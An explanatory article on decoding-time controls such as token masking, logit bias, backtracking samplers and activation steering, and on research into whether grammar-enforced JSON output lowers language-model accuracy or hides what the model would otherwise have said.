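# Do decoding-time controls make a language model's output incoherent or misleading?

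## How a decoding-time control changes a model's output

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and a developer can intervene at any step. A decoding-time control is any intervention that changes the output during generation without changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Developers use these controls to make a model return data that other software can read, to keep certain words out of its answers, or to make those answers more cautious or honest. The controls cost far less than retraining and take effect at once. But part of the text then comes from the control, and a reader who sees only the finished text cannot tell which part. The control sometimes makes the text repetitive or ungrammatical, and sometimes leaves it fluent but misrepresents what the model would otherwise have said.

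### From scores to text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word, or a punctuation mark. At each step the network takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

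The program that runs the model still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability, so "that" would be chosen about one time in twelve. Most systems sample with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and unlikely tokens become even less likely.

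The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If a control forces a token into the text, the model conditions everything after it on that token, just as it would on a freely sampled one.

### Where the controls act

Masking works on the probabilities. It sets those of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If a developer masks "all" in the textbook example, "the" rises to 0.59, "your" to 0.26 and "that" to 0.15. The commonest use is grammar-constrained decoding, in which a parser follows the text and masks, at each step, every token that would break a given grammar or JSON schema. (JSON is a plain-text format for labelled data; a schema lists the fields and the values that each may take.)

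A logit bias is a gentler control that adds a fixed number to one token's logit before softmax. Because softmax exponentiates, a bias of *b* multiplies that token's odds by e^*b*. A bias of −1 on "all" cuts its probability from 0.44 to about 0.23. According to OpenAI's API reference, values can range from −100 to 100, and the extremes amount to a ban or an exclusive selection. The ban applies to tokens rather than words, however, and OpenAI warns on a help page that a banned word can come back with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. A bias on a fragment also affects every word containing it. Removing the idea behind a word is harder still, because the model can use a different word for it. In OpenAI's example, a model told to finish a sentence about making soup, with "pot" discouraged, may offer "saucepan".

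A backtracking sampler acts after the model has generated unwanted text. *Antislop* (2025) describes one that records the tokens and their scores and scans for forbidden phrases after each new token. When it finds a complete phrase, it returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. It waits for the complete phrase because banning the first token outright would also block harmless text that begins the same way. The sampler multiplies the token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), where the developer sets *s* between 0 and 1. When *s* is low, the phrase can still appear if the model strongly favours it.

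Activation steering acts earlier than any of these, inside the network. Each layer computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the context so far, and passes them to the next layer along what engineers call the residual stream. Steering adds something to that stream:

H ← H + αv

Here H is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses this form and injects the vector about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Researchers commonly build a vector by running the model on two contrasting groups of examples and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the layers after the injection process the altered state, and the effect on the output depends on that state and on all the later computation.

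Steering can change every logit in the vocabulary at once, including the relative odds of words the developer never thought about. A mask leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted tokens unchanged at any single step. It also guarantees that forbidden tokens stay out, whereas with a steering vector no particular token is guaranteed to appear or be excluded.

### Feasible mass

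How much a mask changes depends on how much probability it throws away. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the probability that the model had placed on permitted tokens before masking the feasible mass. With F for the feasible mass, h for the text so far and p for the model's own probabilities, masking replaces p with

q(t | h) = p(t | h) / F(h) for a permitted token t, and 0 for any other.

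The Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p is log(1/F). It is 0 when F is 1, because the mask then does nothing, and about 2.3 when F is 0.10. The divergences add up from step to step.

A model asked to label a review it finds ambiguous might assign a probability of 0.90 to opening with "I cannot tell" (treated here as a single token), 0.06 to "positive" and 0.04 to "negative". If the developer restricts the output to the two labels, their probabilities are divided by their total of 0.10, giving "positive" 0.60 and "negative" 0.40. Greedy decoding will then print "positive" every time. The model already favoured "positive" by 3 to 2 before the restriction, so in a narrow sense nothing is invented. But the reader never sees the 0.90, and so cannot distinguish this model from one that originally assigned 0.60 and 0.40 to the two labels.

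Low feasible mass does not always mean that the mask has hidden an abstention (a refusal to answer because the evidence is missing or no option fits). The 0.90 could instead sit on "The", as the start of "The sentiment is positive", in which case the mask has removed little more than a habit of phrasing. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested the hypothesis that the raw, unscaled probabilities of answer labels might let a model express general uncertainty, but the tests did not support this. The total probability on the labels depended more on whether the model had understood the task, and the rescaled probabilities better predicted whether its answer was right.

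However, some of the replies a menu removes are clearly abstentions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) counted every reply that did not parse as one of four letters as a refusal, including uncertainty disclaimers, content-policy refusals and ordinary free-text answers. Most of these replies came from word-lookup questions, where models usually declined on copyright grounds. A four-letter menu would have turned every one of them into a letter. Feasible mass therefore shows how strongly a mask constrains the output, but someone has to read what the model writes without the mask to learn what it overrides.

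Even a mask that restricts only phrasing can damage the output, because of the loop described above. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return the answer as a JSON object. Without the mask, the model would have opened with something like "Ok", so the total probability of the first tokens the mask allowed was close to zero. The mask forced the brace, the quotation marks and the field name, and the model then filled in 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, not of x. When the model could first read an unconstrained draft, it put nearly all its probability on the correct answer, 14.

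### Token by token or the whole string

Masking over several steps causes another distortion, unrelated to abstention. Suppose a grammar permits only two strings, "ab" and "cd". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "c" with probability 0.4. The probability of "b" after "a" is only 0.1, while the probability of "d" after "c" is 0.9.

At the first step both "a" and "c" are legal, so the mask changes nothing and the model picks "a" with probability 0.6 and "c" with probability 0.4. At the second step the mask forces the only legal continuation, so the output is "ab" with probability 0.6 and "cd" with probability 0.4. Without the mask, the model would write "ab" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "cd" with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so "cd" would account for 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86, of its grammatical outputs.

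| Output | Model's own probability | Token masking | Conditioning on the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ab" | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| "cd" | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| anything else | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Masking has reversed the model's preference. A string's masked probability equals its original probability divided by the product of the feasible masses along its path. Perversely, this gives the biggest boost to the string whose path the model was least likely to continue with allowed tokens.

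*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) named the repair, which is to sample from the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the grammatical ones and rescaled, as in the last column of the table. The paper showed how far token masking can depart from this distribution, using Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. Under token masking with a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The first digit could be 0 or 1 with roughly equal probability, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, work out the same grammar for a model that gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each step. Masking gives 00000 a probability of one half, compared with one in seventeen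 under grammar-aligned decoding, because the grammar accepts seventeen strings and the model gives them all equal probability.

To sample correctly, a decoder would weight each permitted token by the probability that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce a valid string. Park and colleagues call this weight expected future grammaticality. In the toy grammar, it is 0.1 after "a" and 0.9 after "c". Multiplying these weights by the model's probabilities for the two tokens, 0.6 and 0.4, gives the 0.06 and 0.36 in the table. Ordinary masking in effect sets the weight to 1 for every permitted token.

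Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking and whole-string conditioning agree at a step exactly when this weight is the same for all permitted tokens. Loose formats often come close to meeting this condition, but narrow or deeply nested ones do not. The researchers measured the gap between the two methods by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outputs. The distance is 0.46 for the toy grammar. For the model Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings and reached 0.996 on strings of balanced parentheses, where the two distributions barely overlapped.

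Computing the weight exactly is impractical because it is a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. For simpler models, dynamic programming avoids listing every continuation by reusing partial results. This fails for a neural network because its next-token probability depends on all the earlier tokens together and can't be broken into separate parts for each grammar rule. The grammar can also make the computation hard even when the model is simple. Nie and colleagues proved that for a model that draws each token independently of the others, computing the weight exactly for a general context-free grammar is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm.

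Rejection sampling gives exact samples by letting the model write freely and discarding any draft that breaks the grammar. It would keep 42% of the drafts in the toy case, but only about one in ten million for Qwen3-8B with a balanced-parentheses grammar.

That leaves approximations, which have had uneven results. Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, an algorithm that begins as plain masking and corrects its weights after every sample. Over 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B on one string-editing problem, it produced 1,588 correct programs, compared with 12 for masking. On another, it produced 69 compared with masking's 363, because ASAp converged slowly and masking's bias favoured the most likely output. Özgü and colleagues found ASAp up to 20 times slower than masking. They propose a small learned correction based on the parser's state, which cuts the divergence from the target four- to fivefold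 and takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking. A closer match to the target does not necessarily produce better answers. In *GrammarRL* (2026), sampling methods that generated ten candidates each brought no meaningful gain over greedy decoding on one benchmark, and the most elaborate of them scored 0.236, compared with 0.339 for greedy decoding.

None of this work helps with the ambiguous review. That case has a single step, so conditioning on the whole output also gives 60/40. Grammar-aligned decoding restores the model's relative probabilities among the permitted outputs, but in this case the model's most probable output was not permitted. Only changing the permitted outputs could help, for example by adding an escape value such as "insufficient evidence" that lets the model abstain.

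*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning held fixed, masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer if the constraint permits that answer. The examples above are consistent with this theorem. In the toy grammar, "ab" rises from 0.06 to 0.60 and "cd" from 0.36 to 0.40, so both become more probable even though their order flips, and only invalid strings lose probability. The theorem doesn't apply to the review if "I cannot tell" is the right reply, because the mask forbids that reply and lowers its probability from 0.90 to zero. The theorem also doesn't settle the separate dispute over how grammars affect accuracy on reasoning tests in practice, where the prompt and the reasoning rarely stay fixed.

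### Incoherent output and misleading output

Output is incoherent if it is ungrammatical, repetitive or illogical. Well-formed output can still be misleading if a reader mistakes it for the model's own judgement when the control produced it. These two problems have to be measured in different ways.

Incoherence is visible in the text, so researchers can measure it from the text alone. In steering work, they often use another language model to score it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) searches for the layer and strength that most bring out the desired trait while keeping the average coherence score at 75 or above. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) tracks a combined score for fluency and format, which drops as the steering coefficient grows. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing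 Coherence* (2026) also measures response length and cross-entropy, which is how improbable a text's tokens are to a language model.

Masks can produce incoherence too. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, left one condition out of their experiments because its output was incoherent. In that condition, a grammar enforced a format that the prompt never mentioned. A likely cause is low feasible mass, since a model that isn't told the format is unlikely to put much probability on the tokens the grammar requires.

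Scoring the text alone will not detect misleading output. A label such as "positive" is fluent, valid and short even when it misleads. An evaluator has to compare the output with what the model does when the control is off, by measuring the probability the model gives to the permitted tokens at the point of decision, the distance between the two output distributions, or the share of unconstrained replies that abstain. Developers tend to have parse rates and coherence thresholds available, but these don't measure whether output is misleading. If anything, incoherence is the safer failure, since a garbled answer gives the reader a reason to distrust it.

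### Form and content

A control on form governs how an answer looks, such as whether it is JSON or prose, while a control on content governs what the answer may say. Controls on content include topic bans and methods that push a model towards or away from refusing. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), for example, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a prompt that stresses safety, and uses the comparison to decide whether to raise or lower the probability of refusal tokens.

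Most of the evidence on decoding-time controls concerns form, partly because form is convenient to study. A maths problem has the same right answer in prose or in JSON, so a researcher can score both. Safety filters depend on controls of content, and findings about form apply to them only in part. A format grammar usually meets the condition in the theorem by Nguyen and colleagues, because the answer field can hold any value. A content control may not meet it, because its purpose is to remove answers that the model would otherwise give, and some of those may be correct.

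The software does not distinguish restrictions on format from restrictions on content. A restriction to two labels would reach the decoder as a JSON schema, through the same interface as a rule about braces and commas, and the developer who wrote it may well have thought of it as formatting.

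## JSON grammars and accuracy on reasoning tests

Researchers have disputed since 2024 whether a language model reasons worse when its answer has to be JSON. The dispute has lasted partly because the early comparisons changed more than the grammar. When developers move from prose to enforced JSON, they usually change the prompt too, the model may state its answer before working it out, and the scoring software must parse different text. Later experiments separated these effects, and most found that the loss came from something other than the token mask that enforces the grammar. One group still finds a large loss from the mask itself.

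### The first measurements

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks. GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems, Last Letter asks for the last letters of several names joined together, and Shuffled Objects asks where things end up after a series of swaps. The models answered in prose, in JSON requested by the prompt, or in JSON mode, an API setting that forces the output to be valid JSON. The team varied the prompt wording and had another model, Claude 3 Haiku, extract the final answer from each reply, so that small departures from the format would not count as errors. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

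| Model and task | Prose | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |

In four of the six rows, accuracy falls at each step to the right, and Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally do more damage to reasoning. They also noticed a simpler cause for the most striking figures. On Last Letter, every GPT-3.5 reply in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Because a model writes from left to right, it gave its answer before doing any reasoning. JSON mode guarantees valid syntax but does not set the order of the fields. A grammar that required the reasoning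 first would have prevented this.

Several other results don't fit the conclusion well. LLaMA 3 8B scored 16 points higher on GSM8K in JSON mode than when the prompt only asked for JSON. GPT-3.5's score of 25.2 on Last Letter has a standard deviation of 29.1 across prompt wordings, so the wording mattered at least as much as the format. Claude 3 Haiku scored 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt specified a schema and 87.0% when it only asked for JSON. About 60% of its replies to the schema prompt failed to parse, which probably explains much of the difference.

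The team also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer schema enforcement, which guarantees the fields as well as the syntax. It scored higher than both looser kinds of JSON on all three tasks. On GSM8K it scored 91.7%, compared with about 87% for each of the looser kinds and 94.6% for prose, and on Last Letter it beat prose by three points. This suggests that strictness itself did not lower accuracy, since the strictest setting did not score lowest.

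JSON mode often improved accuracy on classification tasks. When picking a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 41.6% of the time in prose and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces errors in choosing one.

### The reply from .txt

The company .txt, which disputed these findings, has a commercial stake in the question. It announced an API for schema-enforced output in *Your schema is a contract. We enforce it*, and it develops Outlines, a widely used open-source library for the same purpose. Readers can still check its reply, because Tam and colleagues had published their models' raw outputs. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt examined the outputs of Llama-3-8B on Last Letter.

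One complaint concerned the prompts. The prose prompt specified the wording of the reply, including the phrase "The final answer is". The prompt for JSON mode told the model that it must use "the tool", but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema. A low score with this prompt is weak evidence of how a grammar affects accuracy when the prompt matches the grammar.

The other complaint was about scoring. Kurt extracted the answers from one set of stored prose replies in different ways. The model scored 35% with a strict text pattern that accepted only "answer is" followed by four letters, and so rejected replies such as "The answer is AAA R." It scored 57% when Claude extracted the answers, and 61% with a handful of looser patterns that Kurt wrote by hand. The extraction method alone changed the score by up to 26 points, more than most of the effects attributed to grammars in this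 dispute.

Kurt then replaced a worked example that used two names with one that used four, as the questions did, and reran the task. Enforcing the answer pattern raised accuracy from 66% to 68% when both conditions used the same prose prompt, and from 73% to 77% when both used the same JSON prompt. He also reports small gains on GSM8K (77% to 78%) and Shuffled Objects (41% to 44%).

These reruns are good evidence that a grammar need not reduce accuracy when the prompt describes the format, but weak evidence for Kurt's stronger claim that structured generation improves performance. Last Letter has 150 questions, so a four-point difference is about six answers, and the reruns cover only one model. The enforced pattern also required exactly four letters, which gave the decoder information about the answer as well as its layout.

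A developer's test of Google's Gemini also suggests that the prompt affects accuracy. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, Castillo found that Gemini scored 86.18% on Shuffled Objects when the schema was set only in the API's configuration, against 97.15% when it answered in prose. When Castillo included the runs with the schema in the prompt, structured output performed about as well as prose overall.

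### The same prompt with and without the grammar

Kurt had varied only the grammar, but on one model. In April 2026, Lee and colleagues did the same on ten models in *The Format Tax*. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four were commercial models available through APIs. The reasoning tests were MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. A format prompt contained the grammar, two worked examples, or both. The researchers ran each prompt once with the model writing freely and once with the grammar enforced. They gave credit for a correct answer even if the output was malformed.

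For the open-weight models, asking for the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with a grammar lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The researchers tested each of 72 combinations of model, task and format for statistical significance. They found a significant effect in 39, and in 36 of those it appeared with the prompt alone. The grammar contributed in 15 and was the only cause in 3. Describing the schema more fully or adding examples did not remove the loss.

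Enforcing the grammar lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, but by more in some settings. For JSON on MATH-500, the mean loss across the six models was 6.6 points when the prompt asked for the format and 11.0 when the grammar enforced it. For SmolLM3-3B, the smallest model, the loss rose from 11.9 points to 22.8. A developer who uses a small model for mathematics should therefore expect a larger loss from enforcement than the average.

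Enforcing the JSON grammar raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for prose answers. A higher parse rate therefore doesn't show that the answers have improved.

Merely asking for a format can make a model worse at mathematics, and Lee and colleagues point to the length of the working as an explanation. About 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the same model's prose answer to the same question. Of the questions that a model got right in prose, it got roughly a quarter wrong in a structured format, and more than 40% wrong where the format had shortened or lengthened the output most. The pattern was nearly identical with and without the grammar. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a model asked to fill in a "reasoning" field often writes a less complete argument.

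The format occasionally helped, for reasons that support this explanation. On ZebraLogic, 16% of olmo3.1-32b's prose replies were guesses without any working, and the format's required reasoning field prevented this.

Writing quality also fell when Lee and colleagues asked several models for open-ended pieces in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, without using a grammar. Another model graded the pieces. The score for qwen3-8b fell by 13.7 points from 51.5. It fell by 10.1 points when the markup was removed before grading, so most of that drop reflects the writing rather than the grader's bias against LaTeX commands.

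### Newer commercial models and one collapse

The commercial models mostly avoided this loss of accuracy. When the format was requested but not enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average over its prose baseline, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Enforcing JSON did not reduce the accuracy of Haiku or Grok either. Lee and colleagues could not determine whether vendors' training on schemas, other training or scale explains the difference. Four models are too few to represent commercial systems in general, but they show that a format need not reduce accuracy.

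GPT-5.4 nano was an exception when a grammar enforced a format other than JSON. Its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped by 59.4 points under an XML grammar and 28.7 points under a LaTeX grammar, but was slightly above its baseline under the JSON grammar. It lost less than three points when the same formats were requested but not enforced, so the large drops came from enforcing the grammar.

The outputs shrank from between 130 and 200 tokens to between 50 and 90, and the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With one of the same XML prompts and the same grammar, GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI optimised the newer model's structured output for JSON and that this did not carry over to other grammars. A program that checks only whether the XML is valid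 would accept the placeholder phrases, though a person would see at once that they are not answers.

### A proof that masking cannot lower accuracy

In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues set out to settle the matter mathematically. Their proof starts from the fact that masking divides a string's probability by the feasible masses along its path, here called F₁, F₂ and so on. For a correct answer Y* of T tokens, which the unmasked model produces with probability P(Y*), the masked probability is

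P(Y*) / (F₁ × F₂ × … × F_T)

Each feasible mass is between 0 and 1, so dividing P(Y*) by their product cannot make it smaller. If the mask removes a token with positive probability at any step, the result is strictly larger. Expected accuracy on a question is the probability of producing the correct answer, so masking cannot lower it.

The algebra is sound, but the result applies only under three conditions. The prompt and the expected format must stay the same, so the result doesn't cover comparisons of JSON with prose. The reasoning must also stay the same, because constraining it may remove good lines of thought along with bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues show that accuracy could then rise or fall. Finally, the mask must permit the correct answer.

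The last condition is that the scoring counts any answer the software cannot parse as wrong. Suppose a model replies with a correct JSON object 30% of the time and with a correct plain sentence, "The answer is 14", 60% of the time. Under strict scoring its accuracy is 30%, and a JSON grammar can only raise that. Under lenient scoring its accuracy is 90%, but the grammar forbids two-thirds of those correct replies, so accuracy would fall unless the masked model turned nearly all of them into correct JSON.

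Masking can badly distort the distribution even when all the theorem's conditions hold. If "cd" is the correct answer in the earlier two-string grammar, masking raises its probability only from 0.36 to 0.40, when 0.86 is attainable. The theorem compares masking only with unconstrained decoding, so it doesn't show how much better another decoder might do.

Expected accuracy also doesn't measure what happens to the remaining probability. In this example, the unmasked model writes invalid output 58% of the time. Masking moves 4 of those percentage points to the correct answer and the other 54 to "ab", which is valid but wrong. Strict scoring gives a parse error and a well-formed wrong answer the same score, but software can detect a parse error and try again. A developer who sampled many times and kept the most common valid answer would get "cd" from the unmasked model and "ab" from the masked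 one.

### What the masks added in practice

Nguyen and colleagues also ran experiments, on open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and separated two kinds of constraint that Kurt's test had combined. A format constraint lets the answer field hold any string, while a validity constraint also enforces what the developer knows about the answer in advance, for example that a Last Letter answer has exactly four letters.

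Format constraints alone often barely changed accuracy. When models reasoned in prose and then wrote a short JSON answer, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% on Last Letter with or without the format constraint, and Gemma2-9B went from 42.5% to 42.6%. Also requiring a four-letter answer raised the scores to 71.0% and 56.6%. In one example, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the four-letter rule, the answer was "oyaa".

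That correction worked because the reasoning was right and the developer knew the answer's length for certain. A length rule would also force a four-letter answer when the reasoning was faulty, removing a visible sign of the error.

The largest gains came where the model had to put its reasoning inside the JSON, and they are mostly gains in parsing. Gemma2-9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K with both kinds of constraint. It scored 0% without them because only 0.2% of its replies parsed, not because it failed at arithmetic. The scoring rejected JSON that followed an explanation or was inside a Markdown code block. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem harsh, but argue that a schema should permit every format the evaluator accepts.

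However, a valid format did not guarantee a correct answer. With both constraints on and the reasoning inside the JSON, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter. Kurt had reported 77% for a Llama 3 model of the same size on the same task, also with an enforced JSON schema, but with a prompt that included a matching worked example. The two tests differ in other details, but enforcement is unlikely to explain the 75-point gap, since both set-ups enforced JSON.

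A smaller experiment shows that the effect depends on which tokens a mask removes. The researchers asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words left the accuracy of Qwen3-4B at 92.6%, because the model would have written one of them anyway. When the mask banned both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell to 83.4%. Every review still had a suitable label available, but the model chose less reliably among words that the prompt had not told it to use.

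Constraining the reasoning gave mixed results, as the theory had suggested. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on a 2026 mathematics competition from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score from 62.2% to 55.6%.

### The case against the decoder

Reddy and colleagues ran what looks like the same experiment as Lee and colleagues in the same year and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested six models on MATH-500 with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described a JSON schema, and with the schema prompt plus a grammar. Describing the schema lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points. Adding the grammar lowered it by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points, which they attribute to low feasible mass.

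Differences in scoring rules explain much of the apparent conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' results. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Study and test | Credit for right answers in malformed output | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues: Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | No | 0.0 | 86.7 |
| Reddy and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | No | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| Reddy and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Yes | 71.2 | 43.6 |
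| Lee and colleagues: six open models, three tests | Yes | 57.3 | 55.7 |

The two middle rows describe the same model on the same benchmark. If only valid JSON counts, the grammar gains three points, which agrees with the theorem. If any right answer counts, it loses nearly 28. (The enforced score is the same in both rows because it comes from the strict results, but this model's constrained output was valid 98% of the time in a separate run, so lenient scoring could hardly have changed it.)

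If the figures are taken at face value, the 7B model solves about 71 problems in 100 when the prompt asks for JSON, but only about 40 of those solutions are in usable form. With the grammar, nearly all the output is usable, but the model solves only about 44 problems. A program that can read only valid JSON therefore gets about four more correct answers. But on balance, about 27 problems have gone from a right answer in broken JSON to a wrong answer in valid JSON, and anyone using the output can't tell these wrong answers from the other answers.

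Reddy and colleagues found that enforcement lowered accuracy by a further 20 points or slightly less on average, compared with about 4 for JSON on the same benchmark in Lee and colleagues' study. Both studies scored answers leniently, so the scoring rule does not explain the difference. Reddy and colleagues used older models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and a schema that split the working into a list of steps. Either could have contributed to the larger drop.

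Some of the difference may also come from how each team extracted and scored the answers. When Reddy and colleagues gave a model its own correct draft and asked it to put the result into JSON, the final answer was right only 73% to 84% of the time. Copying an answer takes no mathematics, so part of the loss probably occurs when the model writes a formula in JSON or when software reads it back out. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues measured an average loss from structured formats of 10.1 points with a rule-based scorer, but only 6.6 points when a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent. The rules had missed correct answers in unfamiliar notation.

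Reddy and colleagues also report a result that conflicts with the gains from validity constraints. On GSM8K, requiring the answer field to hold an integer instead of a string cut a 3B model's accuracy from 81.6% to 63.0%. However, their main results give that model 73.2% with a string field, so the true drop may be nearer 10 points. For current open models, the estimate by Lee and colleagues seems more reliable because it covers more formats and tasks and uses more careful scoring. The larger losses show a risk for small, older models that have no room to reason before the grammar constrains their output.

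### Reasoning first, formatting second

Researchers who disagree about the cause largely agree on a remedy, which is to let the model work in free text and impose the format afterwards. Tam and colleagues already tested this in 2024 by having models answer in prose, then convert their replies to the required format. For most models, accuracy was nearly identical to that of prose alone, though LLaMA 3 8B made some conversion errors.

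Lee and colleagues tested this on their six open-weight models. Using two passes instead of writing the structured answer in one significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly worsened it in 2. In some cases accuracy exceeded the prose baseline, for example by 8 points for olmo3.1-32b on GPQA, so the second pass must do more than avoid a loss. It may give the model another chance at the question, or produce answers that the scorer reads more reliably.

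Turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes hidden reasoning before the visible reply, had a larger but less dependable effect. It improved 43 combinations and worsened 11. It did not restore the writing quality lost in LaTeX, but using two passes recovered part of it.

In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, by Reddy and colleagues, the model first writes an unconstrained draft, then produces the structured output under the grammar with the draft in its context. The draft raises the probability the model gives to tokens the grammar allows. For a 1B model on MATH-500, this probability, called feasible mass, rose from an average of 0.46 to 0.82. Average accuracy across six models and four benchmarks rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 24 points for the 1B model and 9 for the 14B model.

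Some of the advantage comes from the extra text. When the researchers gave both methods the same total number of tokens, the advantage for a 1.5B model on MATH-500 shrank from 23 points to about 3. A 1B model kept a 9-point advantage under the same kind of limit, so the order of the work also matters, at least for some models.

Nguyen and colleagues get a similar benefit in one pass. Their preferred method lets the model reason in prose and applies the grammar only to a short JSON answer at the end, which adds fewer than 15 tokens. On Last Letter, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.7% with this method and 93.3% when it reasoned inside the constrained JSON. The gap could be much larger for small models, with Llama3-8B scoring 71.0% with the method and 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON.

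One pass may not always be enough. Reddy and colleagues tested a 1.5B reasoning model with the grammar applied only at the answer stage, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.2% to 51.2%. When the model wrote a separate draft and a second model formatted it, accuracy was 62.6%. This is a single comparison on a small model, and Nguyen and colleagues saw no such loss from format constraints in their tests.

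According to Lee and colleagues, two passes use roughly twice as many tokens, which may make them too slow for some applications. On Reddy and colleagues' hardware, though, the full MATH-500 run with a 7B model took only 13% longer than with ordinary constrained decoding.

The extra pass also preserves the model's draft from before the grammar was applied, so a developer can compare it with the final field. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, the formatting step turned between 16% and 27% of correct drafts into wrong answers, depending on the model, and corrected at most 3.3% of wrong drafts, so when the draft and the JSON disagree, the draft is more likely to be correct.

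## Trained format compliance compared with enforced compliance

A model can also learn during training to follow formats, and can then write valid JSON without a mask. This doesn't guarantee valid output, because the model can still produce a stray token. But the format comes from the model's own probabilities, which a mask would override. Judging what enforcement adds requires comparing it with what training already achieves, and counting correct values as well as valid replies.

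### Why OpenAI used both

In August 2024 OpenAI launched a feature that makes a model's reply match the developer's JSON schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) says the company first trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas. On OpenAI's own benchmark, that model matched the schema 93% of the time. Adding a mask raised the figure to 100%.

OpenAI added the mask because 93% was not reliable enough for developers. Without it, a program making 1,000 requests a day would receive about 70 unusable replies, if the benchmark is typical. The announcement explains less about why training is still worthwhile once a mask guarantees the form, but one reason is that training raises feasible mass. A model that has learned the schema already puts most of its probability on permitted tokens, so the mask seldom has to change the output.

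The 100% figure measures only whether the output matches the schema. OpenAI warns that the values inside a valid object can still be wrong, for example when the model makes a mistake in a step of an equation. A reply can also fail to match the schema if it hits the length limit or if the model refuses the request. The API reports refusals in a separate field.

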